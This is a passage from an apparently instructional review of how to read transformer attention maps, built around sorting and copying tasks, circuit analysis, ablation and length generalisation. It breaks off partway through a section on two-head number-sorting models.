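# Interpreting attention patterns in transformers for multi-step sequence generalisation

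## How attention weights are computed and read

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as words, numbers or symbols, by passing information between their positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most AI assistants that work with language now use it. The transformer's central operation, attention, gives each position a set of weights over the positions it can draw on. Each position's weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Researchers can read these weights out of a trained model and print them as a table, called an attention map, with a row for each position that gathers information and a column for each position it gathers from.

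Attention maps can suggest how a model works. When a transformer sorts a list, the row that produces the next number often has its largest weight on that same number in the input, so the map resembles a diagram of sorting. Vaswani and colleagues thought that attention might make models easier to interpret, and they included example maps in an appendix. Many later studies use small models that sort, copy, reverse or otherwise rearrange short sequences. Researchers know the correct steps for these tasks in advance and can compare the map with them, sometimes after reordering its columns to match the correct output. It is less clear how much this comparison establishes, especially when the model is given sequences unlike those it was trained on.

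### From scores to weights

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are single numbers in a sorting task and words or pieces of words in a language model. The original transformer converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the sequence, because attention by itself does not account for order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

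The attention part has several heads that run in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices, so it produces its own map. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention part. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, so it produces 144 maps for a single sentence.

A head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine the weights; the values are the material that the weights then mix. To fill the row for one position, the head takes that position's query and forms its dot product with the key of every available position, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. This gives one score per pair of positions. For all positions at once, the calculation is

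Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values as rows, and d is the number of entries in a key. The division by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so long vectors tend to produce large scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where training makes very slow progress.

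The softmax turns a row of scores into a row of weights. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. For example, if one position draws on three items with scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. These sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for this position is 0.67 times the first item's value, plus 0.24 times the second's, plus 0.09 times the third's.

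The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same row as 2, 1 and 0. Larger differences concentrate more of the weight on the highest-scoring item. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 moves the weights to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 without changing the ranking. An available item never gets a weight of exactly zero. A weight measures only an item's share of its own row. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the underlying scores are not comparable between different queries, and that there is no obviously right way to normalise them.

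Most language models generate text from left to right, so a position must not draw on later tokens. The causal mask enforces this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. In the example, masking the third item would leave scores of 2 and 1 and weights of 0.73 and 0.27. All nonzero weights in a masked map therefore lie within a triangle, and the first row always has a weight of 1 on the first token because that token can attend only to itself.

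The original transformer was an encoder-decoder. Its encoder processes the whole input without a mask, and its decoder produces the output one token at a time. In the decoder's cross-attention, the queries come from the output side and the keys and values come from the encoder, so the map is a rectangle with outputs as rows and inputs as columns. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) uses a model of this kind. A decoder-only model puts the input and output into one sequence. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) trains such a model on sequences like 8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8, where SEP separates the unsorted list from the sorted one. The interesting part of that map is the block with rows from after the separator and columns from before it.

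### Where information comes from and what a head passes on

An attention head adds its output to the vector at a position rather than replacing that vector. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every head reads from the stream and writes to it, so layers can pass information to one another through it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into one number per possible token, called a logit. A higher logit means a more probable token. Because the stream at a position accumulates information from other positions, a column labelled "5" in a late layer marks the position where the 5 was input, but the vector there may also hold information about other tokens.

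Elhage and colleagues show that an attention head performs two separable operations. The query and key matrices form the QK circuit, which determines where information comes from. The value and output matrices form the OV circuit, which determines what an attended position contributes to the residual stream of the position that attends to it. The attention map shows only the result of the QK circuit.

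The sorting example illustrates this division. Urdshals and Urdshals, following an earlier analysis by McDougall, describe an idealised solution for a single-layer model. When the model has just produced the 3, the QK circuit gives most weight to the smallest number in the context that is larger than 3, which is the 5. The OV circuit copies the attended number by raising its logit, so the next output is 5. If the OV circuit lowered that logit instead, the attention map would look the same, but the head would make the correct answer less likely.

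Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record all its attention maps, then runs again with the maps frozen at those values. In a model without MLPs (and ignoring normalisation), the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the frozen maps already determine which positions information comes from, and the remaining operations only move and add that information in a fixed way.

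The separation of the QK and OV circuits also causes characteristic errors. In a one-layer model, the OV circuit's output depends only on the attended token, not on the token attending to it. Suppose one head attends back to "keep" to help the model complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay" whenever it attends to "keep", so it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found such errors in the weights of their models.

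In a second layer, the two circuits no longer act on the tokens alone. A later head computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that already includes the outputs of earlier heads, so one head's output can change where another head attends. This lets a transformer carry out tasks whose steps depend on earlier ones, but it also means that a single attention map from a deeper model can seldom be interpreted on its own.

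### New sequences and the source of earlier outputs

Multi-step generalisation means performing correctly on new sequences, new lengths or new combinations when a task takes several operations and later ones rely on the results of earlier ones. The mildest form of novelty is a new sequence of a familiar kind, such as an unseen list of ten numbers from the usual range. Urdshals and Urdshals checked that none of their validation sequences had occurred in training. Tang and colleagues go further by testing new combinations, whose individual symbols or rules may have occurred in training but never all together, so a model cannot succeed by recalling complete examples.

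Length generalisation means performing correctly on sequences longer than any in training. A good score on new ten-number lists is weak evidence of performance on lists of twenty. Vaswani and colleagues encoded positions with sine and cosine waves partly because they thought this might let the model extrapolate to greater lengths. Learned position vectors gave nearly identical translation results, so the choice was based on this possible benefit rather than a measured one.

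Test results also depend on whether the model is given the correct earlier outputs or its own. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts each output token from the correct earlier outputs. This is the usual way to train, and it is convenient for collecting attention maps because one pass over the finished sequence gives every row. In free-running generation, the model predicts from its own earlier outputs, including any mistakes. Suppose the sorting model produces 3 and then, wrongly, 8. By the rule above, it should next attend to a number larger than 8, but there is none, so it never outputs the 5. Teacher forcing would have replaced the 8 with the correct 5 before the next prediction, and the map would show no sign of the error.

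Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, give the standard calculation. If each token has an error probability of ε when everything before it is correct, an output of L tokens is entirely correct with a probability of about (1 − ε)^L. At an error rate of 1 per cent per token, the chance of at least one error is above 0.86 in 200 tokens and just under 0.10 in a ten-number list. Researchers dispute how much this matters in practice. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) cites studies on both sides and finds, from its own analysis, that language models trained by teacher forcing do accumulate errors. It also finds that perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a given text, does not reflect this accumulation.

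Bachmann and Nagarajan worry more that teacher forcing can keep a model from learning the task at all. Their example is a graph in which several paths lead out from a central node and only one ends at the goal. Once the model is given the correct first step, it can find each later step by looking up the one edge that leads onward. Only the first step requires working out which path reaches the goal, and the models failed to learn that step. A teacher-forced attention map from such a model could show edge look-ups in almost every row, which a reader might well mistake for path-finding.

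### Three claims that a map may have to support

A large weight on an item can be evidence that a head attends to the item, that the item's information reaches the output, or that the model needs that information to get the answer right. Each claim needs a different test. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested all three on the same heads. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If Mary and John have gone to a shop and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". The model preferred the correct name to the other one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples.

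Reading a head's attention weights shows whether it attends to an item. The model computes these weights as it runs, so they don't have to be estimated. The main risk is choosing an example that shows the pattern unusually clearly, and averaging over many inputs guards against this. Wang and colleagues found that a small group of late heads, which they call name movers, gave the correct name an average weight of 0.59 across the sentences they tested.

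Finding out whether the item's information reaches the output requires tracing what the head writes. Wang and colleagues took the vector at each name's position, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix and converted the result into logits, as if the head had attended to that name alone. For the three name movers, the name was among the five highest logits in more than 95 per cent of samples, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, attended to names in much the same way but lowered the logit of the name they attended to. A reader who saw only the attention maps would probably have assumed that these heads raised it.

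Path patching adds a causal test to tracing. The researcher runs the model on one input but replaces the signal along a chosen route between components with the signal that route would carry for a different input. If the output changes, the route carried something that affected it. Wang and colleagues patched the direct routes from single heads to the logits, using signals from inputs with unrelated names. Patching a name mover head sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name, while patching a negative name mover head increased it.

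*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe, a weaker but common tool. The researcher trains a simple linear classifier to predict some property, such as an item's rank in a list, from the model's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that point and easy to decode, but later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes probing as correlational unless an intervention backs it up.

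Ablation tests whether the model needs the information by removing or neutralising a component and measuring what the model loses. The simplest version sets a head's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's usual average output and zero is an arbitrary replacement. They preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a set of reference sentences. Their reference sentences contained three unrelated names, so the average preserved the fact that the head outputs a name but not which name.

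Barez and colleagues express the result as a necessity score, which is one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before. A fall in accuracy from 90 to 30 per cent gives a score of about 0.67. For their sufficiency score, the researcher ablates everything except the chosen components and measures how much performance remains. They recommend comparing both scores with those for random sets of the same number of components.

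A low necessity score is harder to interpret than a high one. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, backup heads that were normally inactive in this role took over. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the problem more generally. If two heads do the same work, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot. A head's necessity score therefore depends on what else remains in the model, and a head may contribute to the intact model's output even if removing it has no effect.

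Correctly identifying the heads can still leave most of the mechanism unexplained. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) used attention maps from a two-layer language model to identify induction heads, which help continue a repeated phrase by attending to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In the standard account, a few simple routes feed these heads. When the researchers kept only those routes intact, the account explained 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding routes through which first-layer heads pass information from the same few positions raised the figure to 48.6 per cent.

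Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the choice of dataset as part of the behaviour under study, because a component can act differently on different inputs. In a sequence task, an ablation on lists of the training length shows which heads the model needs at that length. The researcher has to repeat the ablation on longer lists to find out whether the model needs the same heads there.

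## Sorting coloured shapes and redrawing attention in output order

In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2022) trained small transformers to copy, reverse, group and sort lists of coloured shapes. They collected attention maps on lists longer than any in training and drew them with the input items rearranged into output order. In a model trained only to sort, the redrawn maps suggested a two-stage process, with one stage in each layer. A model trained on six tasks at once sorted long lists just as accurately, but its first layer seems to have worked differently.

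### The lists and the six tasks

Each item has one of five shapes, one of five colours and one of five textures, so there are 125 possible items. The model receives each item as a vector with a separate entry for every shape, colour and texture, so it doesn't have to learn that a red circle and a red square share a colour. Li and McClelland generated 100,000 lists of 5 to 50 items. They trained the model on the roughly 46,000 lists with 5 to 25 items and used the 54,000 or so longer lists to test length generalisation.

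The grouping and sorting tasks use a fixed order of feature values, such as circles before squares and red before blue. The table shows what each task does to a list of four items: blue square, red circle, red square, blue circle. It leaves out texture, which the sorting tasks use to order items that match in both shape and colour.

| Task | Correct output | Input positions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | blue square, red circle, red square, blue circle | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
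| Reverse | blue circle, red square, red circle, blue square | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Group by shape | red circle, blue circle, blue square, red square | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| Group by colour | red circle, red square, blue square, blue circle | 2, 3, 1, 4 |
| Sort by shape, then colour | red circle, blue circle, red square, blue square | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| Sort by colour, then shape | red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square | 2, 3, 4, 1 |

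Copying and reversing depend only on the order of the input, and sorting depends only on the features of the items. Grouping depends on both, because items within a group must stay in their input order. Grouping by shape therefore keeps the blue square before the red one, as in the input, while sorting by shape and then colour puts the red one first.

The models are decoder-only transformers with one or two standard layers. The sequence contains the input list, then an end token, then the output so far. The end token is the query for the first output item, and each output item is the query for the next. After the last item, the model should produce the end token. Training used teacher forcing throughout.

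### Random labels in place of positions

If a transformer is trained on lists of up to 25 items and tested on lists of 26 to 50 items, with each test length equally common, about a third of the test items are at positions that never occurred in training.

Li and McClelland avoided this problem by giving the items random labels instead of positions. For a list of n items, they drew n different whole numbers from a pool of 50 (numbered 0 to 49 in the workshop version of the paper), put them in ascending order and attached one to each item. The four shapes above might get the labels 3, 17, 22 and 41. The model learns a vector for each label and adds it to the item's vector. Even a five-item list can include any label in the pool, so short lists train all 50 label vectors. The model has to predict each output item's label along with its features.

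Labels indicate the order of items but not the distance between them. The items labelled 17 and 22 are neighbours, and so are the items labelled 22 and 41. Longer lists have more tightly spaced labels. Neighbouring labels are 8.5 apart on average in a five-item list and about 2 apart in a list of 25. A list of 50 items uses the whole pool, so its labels are 0 to 49. The individual labels on a long list are familiar to the model from training, but such close spacing was rare there.

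In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023) developed the same idea concurrently and tested it more widely. At each training step they drew a new ordered set of positions from the range 1 to 2,048. They trained on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested on lengths from 41 to 500. Across 15 tasks, randomising the positions raised test accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. They also confirmed that the sampled positions have to be in order.

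One of their variants, which learns a vector for each position, is equivalent to Li and McClelland's labels. On bucket sort, a simple sorting task, it raised accuracy from 25.9 to 99.5 per cent, where guessing would give 20. But it reached only 52.9 per cent on reversing a string and 53.0 per cent on duplicating one, where guessing would give 50. These figures come from the best of 30 training runs.

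Li and McClelland's models, by contrast, learned to copy and reverse almost perfectly. Their longest test lists had 50 items rather than 500 tokens, but the way the models produce output probably matters too. Each of their queries includes the label of the item just produced, so the model only has to find the next higher label in the input to copy, or the next lower one to reverse. Ruoss and colleagues' model fills in all the outputs at once, in blank slots after the input, so a slot has no record of the previous output item. Working out which input item belongs in a slot seems to require distances or counts, and random labels make distances unreliable.

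Researchers have continued to develop random positions. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, draw continuous values instead of whole numbers. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) applies ordered random positions to language models, gradually widening the sampling range during training. It uses them together with YaRN, a method for adapting a model's position encoding to longer texts.

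### How reordering works

The columns of an attention map normally follow input order. In a sorting task that order is arbitrary, so a head can perform the same operation on two lists yet produce maps that look unrelated. Putting the columns in output order removes this source of variation.

Take the four-item list again, sorted by shape and then colour. Let p(j) be the input position of the item that comes j-th in the correct output. Here p(1) = 2, p(2) = 4, p(3) = 3 and p(4) = 1. If A[i,k] is the weight that the i-th query gives to input position k, the reordered map is

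A′[i,j] = A[i,p(j)]

The i-th query is the token from which the model predicts the i-th output item, so the first query is the end token and the second is the red circle. Suppose that a head always gives a weight of 0.91 to the next output item and 0.03 to each of the other three. (These weights are invented, and the example ignores any attention to tokens outside the input list.) In input order, the large weights are scattered:

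| Query | blue square | red circle | red square | blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end token | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| red circle | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| blue circle | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| red square | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With the columns in output order, the same weights form a diagonal:

| Query | red circle | blue circle | red square | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
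| end token | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| red circle | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| blue circle | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| red square | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

Now suppose that another head gives 0.45 to each item with the same shape as the query and 0.05 to each of the others. In input order, the row for the red circle is 0.05, 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and the row for the red square is 0.45, 0.05, 0.45, 0.05. The large and small weights alternate because the shapes happen to alternate in the input. Output order puts items of the same shape side by side, and the large weights form two blocks:

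| Query | red circle | blue circle | red square | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| blue circle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| red square | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| blue square | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Reordering also makes it possible to average attention maps over many lists, because column 3 then always holds the item that belongs third. In input order, that column might hold a red square in one list and a blue circle in the next, so averaging blurs the pattern. Averaging maps by numerical rank, as in work on finding the k-th smallest number in a list, relies on the same alignment.

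The main limitation is that the analyst has to know the correct answer. The analyst works out p from the finished output, but the model computes its attention weights without p. A clean diagonal shows that the head attends to the correct next item, but not how it identified that item. The method also has no obvious equivalent for ordinary text, where the input usually has no single correct rearrangement.

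Reordering doesn't change any weight, so it adds no evidence to the original map. It can also hide patterns. Suppose a head attends to input position 1 for the first output, position 2 for the second and so on. Its map is a diagonal in input order, but after reordering by p, its large weights fall in columns 4, 1, 3 and 2, which look random. An analyst who saw only the reordered map could easily dismiss this head as noise, so both versions are worth drawing.

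The causal mask can cause similar confusion if a map includes rows for the input items. The mask's zeros form a triangle when the items are in input order, but sorting them into output order scatters the zeros among the other weights, where a reader might mistake them for part of the head's learned pattern.

The formula assumes that the i-th query is the one the correct output would produce, which teacher forcing guarantees. In free-running generation, the model may produce a wrong item, which makes the query wrong too, and a weight off the diagonal may then be appropriate.

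### A two-stage reading of the sorting model

Li and McClelland first applied the method to models trained on a single task, sorting by shape, then colour, then texture. These models had two layers with one head each. The first-layer head tended to spread its attention over the unsorted items with the same shape as the current query, which produces blocks in the redrawn map. The second-layer head attended almost exclusively to the next output item, which produces a diagonal.

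In the four-item example, suppose the model has just produced the red circle. The first head would attend to the circles in the input and the second to the blue circle, which comes next. After the blue circle, the model has to move on to the squares, and information about the circles in the list could help it detect that none are left to produce. This is a plausible role for the first stage, but the attention map can't confirm it because it doesn't show what the head's OV circuit passes on.

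The pattern held when Li and McClelland averaged the attention weights over 1,000 lists of more than 25 items and over models trained from different random starting points. Models trained to group by shape had similar maps. This is fairly strong evidence that the heads attend in the same way on lists longer than those in training.

Li and McClelland also found that attention to the end token rose as the model approached the end of each shape group, by about as much in early groups as in late ones. This was less expected, because the model has to produce the end token only after the whole list. They take the repeated rise as a further sign that the model processes the list group by group.

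This is also compatible with another explanation. Each row of weights must sum to 1, so when there are fewer suitable items, the remaining weight must go elsewhere. If the head attends mainly to items of the current shape that the model has not yet produced, few remain near the end of a group, and the end token may receive the surplus. The rise would still follow the boundaries between groups, but the attention to the end token might contribute nothing useful. Blocking that attention and measuring the loss would help distinguish the two explanations.

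### What the second layer adds

Li and McClelland compared several designs on the same three-feature sorting task. The table gives accuracy on the lists of 26 to 50 items, with the standard deviation over four training runs.

| Design | Order information | Item accuracy (%) | Label accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, one head each | random labels | 99.6 ± 0.1 | 98.4 ± 0.2 |
| One layer, two heads | random labels | 91.0 ± 2.8 | 78.0 ± 5.9 |
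| One layer, one head | random labels | 76.5 ± 3.0 | 51.8 ± 5.4 |
| Two layers, one head each | learned positions | 73.2 ± 11.7 | 40.5 ± 14.3 |
| Two layers, one head each | sinusoidal positions | 57.0 ± 10.8 | 16.5 ± 6.5 |

Item accuracy is the average share of the three features that the model predicts correctly. An item with the right shape and colour but the wrong texture counts as two-thirds correct. A model that always got the shape and colour right and guessed the texture would score about 73 per cent, so the smallest model's 76.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks. For each training run, Li and McClelland reported results from the saved version of the model that did best on the longer lists, which probably makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

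Even the best models made at least one error on many long lists. If label errors were independent, a label accuracy of 98.4 per cent would mean that only about 45 per cent of 50-item lists had every label correct. Li and McClelland found that the share of perfect lists fell with length. The models scored very well on long lists when Li and McClelland allowed up to 5 per cent of predictions to be wrong, which means up to two errors in a list of 50.

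Models with random position labels did much better than those with learned or sinusoidal positions, but length generalisation accounts for only part of the difference, because the latter also did worse on lists of the training lengths. Li and McClelland suggest that learned positions slow training because few lists are long enough to train the later positions much. They suspect that sinusoidal positions did worse because the task requires the model to output each item's position, which most language tasks don't.

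Comparing one-layer and two-layer models tests the two-stage reading more directly. The one-layer models placed the first and last items well, since the first item in the sort order always goes at the start and the last always goes at the end, but they failed in the middle of the list. Their maps showed some attention to upcoming items but no consistent structure across shape groups. Li and McClelland kept the number of trainable parameters about equal across designs, so model size doesn't explain the gap. They suggest that a single layer has to gather context and select the next item at the same time, while two layers can do one after the other.

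One layer with a single head was enough for copying and reversing, with item accuracies of 99.0 and 99.8 per cent. One layer can also be enough for sorting, since Urdshals and Urdshals trained a one-layer model without MLPs to sort plain numbers. In principle, a model could rank the 125 items from 1 to 125 and sort them like plain numbers. The one-layer models' poor results may therefore reflect how they trained as much as any limit on what one layer can do.

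In a one-layer model, the head computes its queries and keys directly from the item and label vectors, and the MLP acts only afterwards. In a two-layer model, the first MLP transforms every vector before the second head selects the next item. This extra processing might account for much of the improvement even if the attention within shape groups did little. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these two explanations. The 2022 paper reports ablations only for models trained on several tasks, so the only evidence for the two-stage interpretation of the sorting model comes from attention maps and the comparison between designs.

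### The same behaviour with a different first step

Li and McClelland next trained models on all six tasks, with a task token at the start of each sequence indicating which to perform. Two layers with one head each were no longer enough. Item accuracy on the longer lists averaged 83.4 per cent and varied widely between training runs. Extra heads helped, especially in the second layer. Models with one head in the first layer and four in the second averaged 99.4 per cent, while those with four in the first and one in the second averaged 77.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

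This result fits the idea that the tasks share a first stage. Grouping by shape and sorting by shape both begin by separating the shapes, so one head in the first layer may serve both, while the second layer has to select items by different rules. The vectors that the model learned for the task tokens also fit this idea. They were similar for grouping and sorting by the same leading feature, and for the two sorting tasks, but similar vectors don't prove that the model performs the same computation.

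In a more direct test, Li and McClelland restricted attention in the best model, which had one head in the first layer and four in the second. The first layer could attend only to the task token, and the second layer only to the next output item. They set all other weights to zero after the softmax, so the remaining weights did not increase to compensate. Accuracy on the grouping and sorting tasks was largely unchanged. They do not claim the same for copying and reversing.

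This test of sufficiency shows that, to sort, the first layer needs information about the task but doesn't need to attend to other items in the shape group. A head that attends only to the task token adds information about the task to each position, but none about the other items. The MLP that follows can then combine this information with the item's own features, for example to emphasise shape over texture. The second layer then compares item vectors that are already adapted to the task.

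When sorting the longer lists by shape, the single-task models averaged 99.6 per cent for items and 98.4 per cent for labels, and the six-task models with the one-and-four arrangement of heads averaged 99.7 and 98.4 per cent. Although their accuracy is almost identical, the first layer seems to gather information from items of the same shape in the single-task models and mainly from the task token in the six-task models.

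The single-task models had no task token, so they couldn't have used the second method even if it was easier to learn. Li and McClelland write that the first layer of these models relied on other items in the group, but the attention maps show only that it attended to them. The sorting task never changed, so the first MLP could have learned to emphasise the right features without information from any other position. If the single-task models still sorted accurately when attention within shape groups was blocked, the two kinds of model would be more alike than their maps suggest.

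The six-task model did retain some attention that follows the group structure. One head in the second layer consistently attended to the first item of the next group in all four grouping and sorting tasks. In the example sorted by shape, this head would attend to the red square while the model was still producing circles. These weights form a short vertical bar in the red square's column of the reordered map. If the columns were in input order, the bar's position would vary from list to list, making the common pattern hard to see.

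### Removing one head at a time

Li and McClelland also ablated each head in the best six-task model separately. Most heads contributed to several tasks, and none was dedicated to sorting or copying. Removing a head affected item and label predictions about equally. The head that attended to the first item of the next group was useful under both teacher forcing and free-running generation.

Removing another head had little effect on any task under teacher forcing, but the head substantially improved accuracy in free-running generation. A researcher who ran only the teacher-forced test would probably have concluded that the head was redundant.

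The difference has at least two possible explanations. The head may help the model to recover after a mistake, an ability that never matters under teacher forcing, or it may make every prediction slightly more reliable. Raising per-item accuracy from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent would hardly show in a teacher-forced average, but it would raise the chance of completing 50 items without error from about 78 to 95 per cent. The ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but examining the head's attention immediately after an error might.

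The same difference appeared when Li and McClelland varied the number of heads. Adding heads to the six-task models made little difference to their learning curves under teacher forcing but greatly improved free-running accuracy. These models also predicted the end token perfectly under teacher forcing but less well when they generated freely. Ending a list at the right point depends on having tracked every earlier item, so accumulated errors are likely to show there.

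### How the layers represent the items

Attention maps show which items a head selects, but the selection depends on how the model represents those items. Li and McClelland found that the single-task sorting model had learned input vectors that reflected the order of the feature values. Shapes close in the sort order had similar vectors, as did neighbouring colours, while the vectors for shape were mostly at right angles to those for colour. A head can therefore compare two items by shape with little interference from their colours.

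The order of the textures was less clear, perhaps because the model gets little practice in comparing them. There are 25 combinations of shape and colour, so a list of 25 items has an average of one item per combination, and texture only occasionally decides the order.

For the six-task model, Li and McClelland averaged the vectors of items with the same shape and colour after each layer. They plotted these averages using principal component analysis, which projects vectors onto the few directions in which they vary most. In the grouping tasks, the first layer's vectors clustered by the feature that defines the groups and did not consistently encode the others. In the sorting tasks, they also clustered by the leading feature, and the second feature formed a ring within each cluster. The second layer then spread the items out along the second feature in the same way in every cluster. If the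 items in every cluster have the same arrangement, one head can use the same rule to move from item to item in each.

In the revised version of the study, *Representations and Computations in Transformers That Support Generalization on Structured Tasks*, Li and McClelland (2023) conclude that the first layer tends to transform the input so that the second can share computation across repeated parts of a task or across related tasks. This role is broader than attention within shape groups. A first layer that attends to the task token can also fill it, as long as it leaves the items in a form the second layer can use.

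They also introduce a way to measure how strongly a layer's vectors represent each aspect of an item. The layers represented an aspect more strongly when it guided attention than when the model only had to read it out at the end. When the model sorts by shape, colour and texture, these features determine which item comes next, and the label is only part of the answer. When it copies, the roles are reversed.

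This may explain why, in the accuracy figures from 2022, each kind of model was more accurate on the information that it needed, or needed most, to find the next item. The two-layer sorting models scored 99.6 per cent for items and 98.4 per cent for labels. The copying models scored 99.0 per cent for items and 100 per cent for labels. Models that grouped by shape, which need the labels to keep each group in its input order, scored 98.4 per cent for items and 99.3 per cent for labels.

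Li and McClelland found that the label vectors also depended on the task, capturing the order of the sequence when the task required it. A copying model has to encode that 22 comes after 17, whereas a sorting model can usually treat the labels as names and copy whichever belongs to the item it has selected.

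## Sorting numbers with one and two attention layers

Sorting plain numbers is simpler than sorting coloured shapes, because a single comparison decides which of two items comes first. In a one-layer model without MLPs, researchers can work out most of the steps from the weights instead of inferring them from attention maps. McDougall (2023), in *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List*, challenged readers to reverse-engineer a two-head model of this kind. Urdshals and Urdshals then trained many versions of it, mostly on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, to see how the training data affect the solution.

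### The tables behind the maps

An attention map shows what a head does with one list. Urdshals and Urdshals multiplied each head's learned matrices to get two tables that cover every list. Both have a row and a column for each of the 52 tokens (the 51 numbers and the separator). The QK table holds the attention score from each current number to every other number. The OV table holds the change in each output's logit when the head gives its full weight to a number. Both tables are approximate, partly because they leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors inside the model.

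The QK and OV tables show how the model finds the next larger number and copies it. In an idealised QK table, the row for 10 has its highest score at 11 and gradually lower scores for larger numbers, while 10 and everything below it score very low. If the list contains 10, 12 and 15, the head scores 12 and 15 separately, based on how far each lies above 10, and the softmax gives more weight to 12. Large positive entries on the diagonal of the OV table make the head copy the number it attends to.

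Qi and Zhong had found the same two patterns in January 2023, in a model with a single head that sorted ten different numbers from 0 to 14. It sorted all 3,003 possible sets correctly, but its QK table wrongly had a higher score for a number attending to itself than for it attending to the number 6 places above, which can be the correct next output. Only nine of the 3,003 sets contain a gap of 6. Qi and Zhong think the model sorted these correctly because it had seen all nine in training. Its loss was highest on one of them. An attention map averaged over random lists would hardly have shown the problem.

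The largest weight in an attention map can also be on the wrong number when the output is right. In McDougall's model, when three numbers are close together, the smallest often gives more weight to the largest than to the middle one. The OV circuit compensates, because attending to a number also raises the logits of numbers slightly below it and lowers those of numbers slightly above it. In an invented example, the current number is 10, and the head gives a weight of 0.45 to 12 and 0.55 to 13. Full attention to 12 would add 4 to the logit of 12 and subtract 1 from that of 13, while full attention to 13 would add 4 to the logit of 13 and 2 to that of 12. The logit of 12 then rises by 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 2 = 2.9 and the logit of 13 by 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.75, so the model correctly produces 12.

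The rule of attending to the next larger number fails if the list contains duplicates, because the next output may equal the current one. Qi and Zhong found a different algorithm in a one-layer model that sorted up to ten digits, with duplicates, and filled in all the outputs at once. For most outputs, the head gave nearly equal weight to all the digits from 0 to 8 in the list, so its map looked as if it selected nothing. The OV circuit did the sorting. For the output at place k, counting from 0, the logit of each digit x was roughly proportional to

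Σ min(0, aᵢ − x) + (k + 0.5)x

where the aᵢ are the digits in the list. The sum penalises x for every digit below it, in proportion to the distance, and the other term favours larger digits more strongly at later places. For the list 3, 8 and place 1, the digits 7, 8 and 9 score 6.5, 7 and 6.5, so 8 wins. At place 0, the digits 2, 3 and 4 score 1, 1.5 and 1, so 3 wins. The only weight that changed much from place to place was the one on a token marking the start of the list, which supplied the second term.

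### How two heads divide the range of numbers

One attention head is enough to sort the numbers. In an earlier write-up, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals report that a one-head model reached 100 per cent accuracy after about 100 training steps. They tracked the QK and OV tables of the two-head model through training to see what the extra head does.

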